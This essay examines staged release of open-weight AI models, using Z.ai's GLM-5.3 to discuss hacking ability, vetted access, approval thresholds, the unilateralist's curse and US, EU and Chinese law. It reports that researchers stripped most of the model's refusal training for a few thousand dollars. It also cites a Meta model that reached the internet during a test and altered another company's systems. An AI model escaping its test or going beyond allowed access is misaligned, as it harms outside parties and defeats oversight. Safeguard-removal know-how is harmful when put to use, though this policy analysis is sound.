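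The two assessments conflict less than they appear to. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success, whereas Anthropic counted only complete attacks. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best American models of September, while Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, announced in April. A model that roughly matches Mythos Preview and trails its successors would produce both sets of results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, combined several tests and found a somewhat longer lag.

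Anthropic has a commercial interest in this, since GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's warning with the views of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models. The findings on ability don't depend on Anthropic alone, since CAISI, Epoch AI and, in October, the security firm Irregular reached similar ones. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

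Anthropic complained that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards", but Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own machines, points out that Anthropic doesn't mention the two-week wait. He thinks both companies could be right, because Z.ai may have spent the two weeks adding safeguards that others could then remove.

Z.ai had argued in August, through Reuters and on X, that developers of open-source software and small security teams also need advanced tools, and that a few closed providers shouldn't control them. An open world, the company wrote, "must also have an open shield." It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and it conceded that it couldn't control what people did with the weights once they were public.

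### What two weeks could change

In the earlier two-period example, a six-month wait was worthwhile only if it had more than an 80% chance of revealing whether the model was dangerous. A shorter wait gives up less benefit, so it can be worthwhile with a smaller chance. If the developer waits *w* weeks out of 52 and has probability *q* of learning whether the model is dangerous, waiting is worth (52 − *w*)/26 × (4 + 5*q*), and publishing at once is worth 8.

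| Length of the wait | Chance of learning the truth must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 3% |
| 4 weeks | 7% |
| 3 months | 27% |
| 6 months | 80% |

By this measure, a two-week stage loses little value, so even a slim chance of finding a problem would justify it. But the calculation assumes that the developer will withhold the weights if it finds one. If the developer will publish regardless, waiting is worth 7.7, slightly less than publishing at once, unless somebody uses the time to reduce the harm.

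Z.ai's stated condition for publishing the weights was that it first complete its assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Neither Reuters nor Axios reports any assessment result that would have led the company to withhold them. Z.ai may have had private criteria, since in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, it tells developers to set warning levels. But private criteria do little to reassure outsiders, and a company will find it awkward to change its mind after announcing that the weights will be out in two weeks.

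The wait could also have allowed time for improvements. Z.ai described three layers of protection: software that screens risky requests, software that monitors the model's work, and training the model to refuse. People who download the weights get only the refusal training. Anthropic's researchers spent about $4,400 on computing to remove most of it. Their version refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with over 90% before, and did no worse on science questions. They estimated that an experienced team could do this for about $1,200. Other people had posted modified versions within days of the release. Two more weeks of refusal training might have stopped a casual user, but could hardly have stopped anyone with a thousand dollars and some expertise. The trusted access programme had the same limit, because anyone with the weights also has the sensitive functions.

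Defenders could have used the time to fix software, but the number of flaws made that difficult. On 18 August, four days into the wait, 2,383 of the 2,436 flaws in Z.ai's register were still under embargo, according to noze, meaning that Z.ai hadn't published their details. Developers usually lift an embargo once a fix is ready, and many security researchers allow 90 days for that. For illustration, if software companies fixed half of the remaining flaws each month, nearly three quarters would remain after two weeks and about 3% after five months.

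Sorting real flaws from false alarms also takes time. noze cites one exercise in which people checked an AI system's 759 crashes by hand and confirmed 9 new flaws. Z.ai's list was already verified, which would have saved its recipients some of that work.

Outsiders could also have tested the model during the wait. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Within a week of the launch, the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI had tested the model and, on 23 July, published a joint preliminary study of one kind of risk. By contrast, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out about three weeks after the weights, too late to affect Z.ai's decision to publish them.

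### A head start for defenders

Anthropic had faced a similar problem in April with a model whose weights it never meant to publish. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how the company announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

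The head start lasted almost five months, roughly ten times as long as Z.ai's. Anthropic could also have ended anyone's access at any point. It kept this arrangement for later models. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking, and offered Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, only to vetted organisations. Anthropic thus made vetting a permanent requirement for access to the dangerous part of the model, whereas Z.ai used it as a temporary stage before publication.

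It is hard to say how much the head start helped, because each of the more than 10,000 flaws defenders found remains a risk until users install the fix. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase. As the Firefox attack by Ament and colleagues showed, finding flaws faster also gives attackers more fixes to study, and they can use what they learn against users who have not yet updated.

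Lambert saw the October wave of newly disclosed flaws as mostly a sign of people working hard to patch the internet. Even the reported strain on emergency response teams seemed to him a sign that the system was working. That is plausible, but disclosures would also surge if defenders had been too slow and were now hurrying to catch up. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing how many of these flaws attackers used before the fixes came out with how many they used afterward.

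A head start can't last longer than the capability lag, which UK AISI put at four to seven months for hacking in the summer of 2026. Lawfare published the objection that such abilities will spread anyway, so governments should concentrate on securing their systems. But the people securing those systems will do it better if they have the best tools to themselves for a few months. The objection is much stronger against permanent vetting than against a head start, which is meant to make use of the time before everyone else catches up.

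### The most open option the evidence supports

Thinking Machines Lab, which released Inkling, proposes a general rule that developers choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step, and use what they learn to decide on the next. The lab asks for evidence about both the model and the world around it. A model is safer to publish if organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress, so a developer might hold back a model this year and publish it next year.

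The company also says that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that wider access lets in more people who might misuse them. It suggests monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and vetting defenders as intermediate steps. It wants these stages to be quick, because what defenders learn from a model loses its value when better models appear.

The rule usefully makes developers justify withholding weights as well as releasing them. Ben Brooks worried in 2025 that companies would withhold weights out of habit, and the rule prevents a company from doing so when it has good evidence of safety. The rule also fits Inkling, which tests showed to be no more dangerous than models already public.

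It gives less guidance in a case such as GLM-5.3. In mid-August the evidence probably supported a monitored service. It is hard to see what Z.ai could have learned in the next two weeks that supported publishing the weights, because the model's abilities hadn't changed and most of the flaws on its list were still under embargo. The decision depends on how much evidence counts as support. A developer that sets the same standard at every step will set it too low at the last one, where it can't correct a mistake. If it opens a service too early, it may have to close the service after a bad week, but that is a much smaller error than publishing the weights too early.

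Thinking Machines also has a financial interest in the intermediate steps, because it sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker. This interest is consistent with the advice, since a company that earns money from hosted fine-tuning can afford to stay at that stage for longer.

### Small trials, insiders and rivals

Small trials miss rare harms. Suppose 100 vetted testers each hold 50 conversations a day with a model for two weeks, or 70,000 conversations. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, the testers have about a 7% chance of seeing it even once. A public service with 10 million conversations a day would produce ten cases daily. Developers should therefore be most reluctant to cut short the monitored service, provided somebody is looking at the logs. Some harms won't appear even there, because they depend on changes that people can make only if they have the weights.

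Vetting favours insiders, so a large company can get into Project Glasswing more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software. A defender in the middle of an attack also has no time to apply for access. Hugging Face ran into this problem in the summer of 2026, while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Axios reports that the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, whose weights were public.

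Z.ai's criticism of closed providers is partly valid here, but its own early testers were also well-connected: they were leading universities and established security firms. Any developer that vets people has to start with those it knows. The developer can reduce the unfairness by publishing the conditions for joining and by letting software maintainers ask for a scan without getting the model, which Z.ai offered to do.

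A rival may also publish first. In August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, other researchers published OpenGPT-2, a copy they had trained themselves for about $50,000 of computing. After that, OpenAI's delay protected very little. Competition was fiercer in 2026, when Chinese developers were releasing strong models within weeks of each other. A company that spent six months on its stages could easily have published a model that was already obsolete.

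This is a good reason to keep the stages short and to reconsider them when a comparable model appears, but not to skip them, because a rival that hasn't published may not do so, or may publish something weaker. Developers also copy each other's precautions. Wagner described Z.ai's plan as a version of Project Glasswing with "Chinese characteristics", and Z.ai adopted it while presenting GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's closed model.

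## Setting the threshold and deciding who signs off

At the end of a staged release, someone has to decide whether to publish the weights, based on test scores, comparisons and the doubts the tests raise. Writing down a threshold in advance makes it harder for people to talk themselves into publishing, but someone still has to choose the threshold and apply it.

### Green, yellow and red

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 sorts models into three zones. Tse and colleagues put a model in the green zone if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if other people remove its safeguards or train it for harm. The developer can then publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitor feedback. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take extra measures, so the developer restricts access or widens it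 in stages. A model enters the red zone when it crosses the framework's threshold for a particular harm, such as hacking or biological weapons. The developer then suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

A closed model can stay in the yellow zone for years behind identity checks and filters, but those measures stop working once a model's weights are public. Most of the yellow options that Tse and colleagues list, such as access for vetted researchers or a hosted service, keep the weights away from the general public. Under the framework, a developer should therefore take the irreversible step of publishing the weights only if the model is green. If a published model later turns out to be red, the developer can't recall the weights, and everyone else has to deal with the risk.

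The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together create more risk than society could withstand. The same weights can therefore become acceptable as defences improve, as they can under Thinking Machines Lab's rule. But under the framework, reviewers make an overall judgement without a formula, so two honest reviewers could put the same model in different zones.

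GLM-5.3 is a hard case. Tse and colleagues cite it as an example of staged access but don't assign it a zone. Z.ai published the weights about three months before the framework appeared, so it broke no rule. But Anthropic's researchers removed most of the model's refusals for a few thousand dollars, so such a model seems unlikely to meet the green zone's condition about modified versions.

### Why the threshold is lower for open weights

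Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The developer of a closed model can reduce the risk by blocking requests and closing accounts. Suppose a developer will tolerate 10 successful misuses a year. If its safeguards stop 80% of attempts, it can offer a closed model that would lead to 50 misuses a year without them. If it publishes the weights and the safeguards stop nobody, it can release only a model that would lead to at most 10.

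This gap depends on what share of misuse attempts the closed service stops. If it stops only 20%, the developer can offer a model that would otherwise cause 12.5 misuses, and the two thresholds are almost the same. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people can get round safeguards on hosted models too. They also allow thresholds for open weights to rise over time if outsiders find and fix enough problems.

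*Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiers of access to models. Most models could stay fully open. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank vets people who want its medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving the weights. Some models might be too dangerous to share under any tier.

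Western developers mostly use if-then rules, in which a test result above a set level triggers a safeguard the company has already chosen. Zhang cites Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos publicly as an example.

| Judgement | Concordia AI and Z.ai | Centre for Future Generations | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Publish the weights | Publish the weights | Public service |
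| Middling risk | Staged or restricted access | Vetted downloads or a sandbox | Public service with extra safeguards |
| High risk | Suspend the release | No release | Vetted organisations only |

The Centre's middle tier is the riskiest of the three, because weights downloaded by vetted users can leak, as LLaMA's did. Neither the Centre nor the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework gives numerical thresholds for open weights. The Centre wants government AI safety institutes to develop them, along with published test methods.

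Anthropic has had trouble applying its own thresholds. Zhang reports that in February 2026, after extensive tests, the company admitted it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state build weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". Anthropic could still offer the model with safeguards and monitor its use. A developer of open weights doesn't have that option, so it has to decide in advance what it will do if tests are inconclusive, and include that in its rule.

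### OpenAI's delay in July 2025

OpenAI planned to publish its open-weight model, later named gpt-oss, in mid-July 2025. Days before that date, chief executive Sam Altman announced that the company needed more time to run safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and didn't know how long this would take. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) also quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, as saying "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI regularly deprecates, or retires, its closed models, but it can't withdraw published weights, and Clark gave this as a reason for a stricter standard.

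OpenAI published the model on 5 August, about three and a half weeks later. By the arithmetic in the earlier two-period example, a wait that short is worthwhile if it has at least a 6% chance of revealing whether the model is dangerous, provided the company would act on the answer.

Outsiders know little about what OpenAI did with the extra weeks. Altman didn't say which areas he meant or what result would have stopped the release. He most likely meant biology and hacking, since OpenAI's worst-case tests covered both. According to the model card, outside experts commented on the testing method and OpenAI acted on some of their recommendations. But the company reviewed the results internally, and no outsider could block the release. Nothing public shows whether anyone objected or whether the delay changed the model.

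*Beyond the Binary*, written while the launch was on hold, says the delay might set an important precedent, but notes that OpenAI was following an internal framework voluntarily and without outside oversight. Both judgements still seem right, because OpenAI postponed the launch for more testing but left no public standard for the next developer to follow.

### When any one of ten developers can publish

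In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group in which any member can act alone. They imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne strain of HIV and must decide whether to publish the discovery. Each scientist means well and makes an honest estimate, but it takes only one to publish. The most optimistic scientist therefore decides for everyone, and is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

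Suppose ten developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging its model safe and publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To bring the group's risk down to the 5% of a single developer, each would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5%.

How much one developer's caution reduces the risk depends on how careful the other nine are. The last column below shows how much the risk falls if the tenth developer reduces its chance of error from 5% to zero.

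| Chance of error at each of the other nine | Chance that someone publishes | Reduction if the tenth never errs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5 points |
| 1% | 13% | 4.6 points |
| 5% | 40% | 3.2 points |
| 10% | 63% | 1.9 points |
| 20% | 87% | 0.7 points |

"Someone else will publish it anyway" is therefore a weak excuse when the other developers are fairly careful. If nine others each have a 5% error rate, a tenth developer's care is still nearly two thirds as effective as it would be if there were no others. When the others are careless, it has very little effect, and the developer would do more good by persuading them to adopt a common standard.

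*Beyond the Binary* describes a case from 2025. Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published an update of its open-weight model R1 that outscored Opus 4 on a combined measure of general ability. That measure didn't test knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its score suggests, but nobody had to check this before DeepSeek published the weights.

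The 40% figure assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they would all make the same mistake, and the chance that someone publishes would be only 5%. Real developers fall somewhere between these two cases. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position share what they know, ask why nobody else has acted, or defer to a group decision. A developer that is about to publish a model when nine competent rivals have held back similar ones should at least find out what worried them.

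### Who could check the decision

The developer knows the most about its model, including the training data and plans for the next version, but it also has the most to gain or lose from the launch. Outside evaluators have less at stake, though a company that chooses and pays them can hire someone else next time. Tse and colleagues say that auditing an open-weight model also requires full access to its weights and internal workings, since attackers will have the same access.

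OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Semafor calls the agreement nonbinding (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The agreement includes none of the Chinese companies that publish most of the capable open-weight models.

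A government can refuse permission to publish, and its intelligence agencies may know who is trying to build a weapon. But it can also refuse permission for the sake of trade policy or to favour a friendly company, and it may be slow, as CAISI was with GLM-5.3.

Requiring several approvals catches more dangerous models but also blocks more safe ones. Suppose each reviewer independently passes 20% of dangerous models and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones.

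| Approvals required | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 10% |
| Two | 4% | 19% |
| Three | 0.8% | 27% |

If every reviewer must approve a release, the most nervous one decides for everyone, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Extra reviewers also add little protection if they aren't independent, as when the auditor and the government both read the developer's test report and run no tests of their own. One careful review is probably enough for most models, but when a mistake could help someone start a pandemic, a second reviewer who runs separate tests is worth the extra false alarms.

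### What the law requires

In early December 2026, neither EU nor US law required developers in general to get a government's approval before publishing weights.

| | Law | Voluntary | Proposed or under discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | Code of Practice | |
| US, federal | Export controls | Testing framework; auditor accord | SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills |
| US, states | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | | |
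| China | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Standards committee's safety framework | Export restrictions on models |

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, and publishing the weights doesn't exempt them. The Code of Practice, which explains how to comply, encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will build on the model, because open-weight models are hard to monitor. Tse and colleagues write that anyone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its abilities or risks takes on the duties of a provider. The Act also lets the European Commission ask a company to withdraw or recall a model, but this would do little about copies people have already downloaded.

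In 2024, NTIA advised the US government to monitor open-weight models and prepare to act, without restricting them yet. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* sets out the alternatives it considered, including a mandatory staged release. NTIA warned that American restrictions would achieve little if other countries kept publishing, that courts might treat weights as protected speech, and that a rule based on size would miss the small image models people already use to make child sexual abuse material. It saw the cost to the government as the main disadvantage of monitoring, but the evidence may also come too late.

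The Trump administration issued an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026 and completed a voluntary testing framework in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House hasn't published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework leaves out open models. The federal government therefore puts more pressure on developers that can still withdraw a model than on developers that publish the weights and can't take them back.

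In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues against this exemption. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test it less because of that. A worst-case evaluation already assumes that attackers will remove a model's safeguards. Some people say that this makes any review pointless, but their objection holds only for a review that tests the safeguards alone.

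MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. He accepts that determined criminals might still find them, but thinks a ban on hosting would make them as hard for ordinary businesses to use as other goods on the dark web. He seems partly right, since the withdrawn Microsoft models stayed available but attracted few downloads.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but leave the release decision to the company. Both use revenue to decide who counts as large. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, goes further and exempts every developer with revenue of $50 million or less. Revenue is a poor test for open weights, because a company that gives its models away may earn little from a dangerous one.

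Congress has several other proposals. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. The three main bills in December would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model's release. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before even the companies' own staff use them, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time given that GLM-5.3 followed GLM-5.2 by two months.

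China's Interim Measures cover both open and closed models, but *Beyond the Binary* found in 2025 that they dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with dangerous abilities. A national standards committee has since urged, but not required, developers and open-source communities to disclose risks and specify prohibited uses. Uren reported in July that export restrictions were still under discussion.

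### The industry letter

On 24 July 2026, while Washington was debating whether to restrict Chinese models such as Kimi K3, a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to Microsoft, more than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Anthropic had not signed it by that date.

The letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue against prohibition because defenders need models as good as the attackers', outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect, and a few closed providers would become single points of failure. They ask the government to give researchers computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

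Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that a company's business model helps predict its position on open weights. It isn't a perfect predictor, since OpenAI signed even though, like Anthropic, it sells access to closed models.

The letter praises testing and simulated attacks, and a company could sign it and still review a model strictly before release, or withhold it. But the letter asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and these would come too late for weights already published. It also doesn't specify what test result should stop a signatory from publishing.

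In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) also opposes a ban but accepts that open weights probably need their own safety rules. He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. This would give companies a reason to meet a threshold set by someone else, but it wouldn't stop a company willing to forgo the money from releasing a model that falls short.

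### The decision record

Whoever signs off should leave a record that a stranger could use to check the decision. Zhang compares stating the assumed attacker in advance to the analysis plans that medical researchers file before a trial, which make it harder to change the question once the answer is in. A useful record would contain:

1. The exact files under review, including any smaller versions.
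2. The harms the reviewers considered, and those they left out and why.
3. The assumed attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, which are Zhang's six attributes.
4. The thresholds, with proof that the company set them before seeing the results.
5. The results with safeguards removed and after harmful training, with the effort spent and what the testers didn't try.
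6. The models used for comparison, and a date after which the comparison expires.
7. The expected benefits, and how many of them a hosted service could provide.
8. The reviewers' estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous, and the chance at which they would have said no.
9. The names of those who decided, who objected and who could have stopped the release, with their financial interests.
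10. What the company will do if it learns of a danger afterwards, such as which hosts and software makers it will warn.

The company may have to keep some details of weapons tests from the public, but an outside reviewer should see them. Item 8 matters most when the tests are inconclusive. Without a number, "we found no evidence of serious risk" could mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in five.

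Several signs suggest that a company is reviewing a model for show:

- It announces a firm release date before the tests finish.
- Nobody can name a result that would have stopped the release.
- The company changes a threshold after the model crosses it.
- Testers get only the finished model with its safeguards on.
- The reviewers report to the person responsible for the launch.
- The company has a safety framework but publishes no assessment against it, as *Beyond the Binary* found with Meta's Llama 4.

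Reviewers who have approved every model so far may still be willing to reject one. A reviewer who rejects one model in ten would still approve 20 in a row about 12% of the time, and a developer with a good safety team may rarely submit a bad model. The changes and delays that reviewers have required of the company are more revealing than their approval record.
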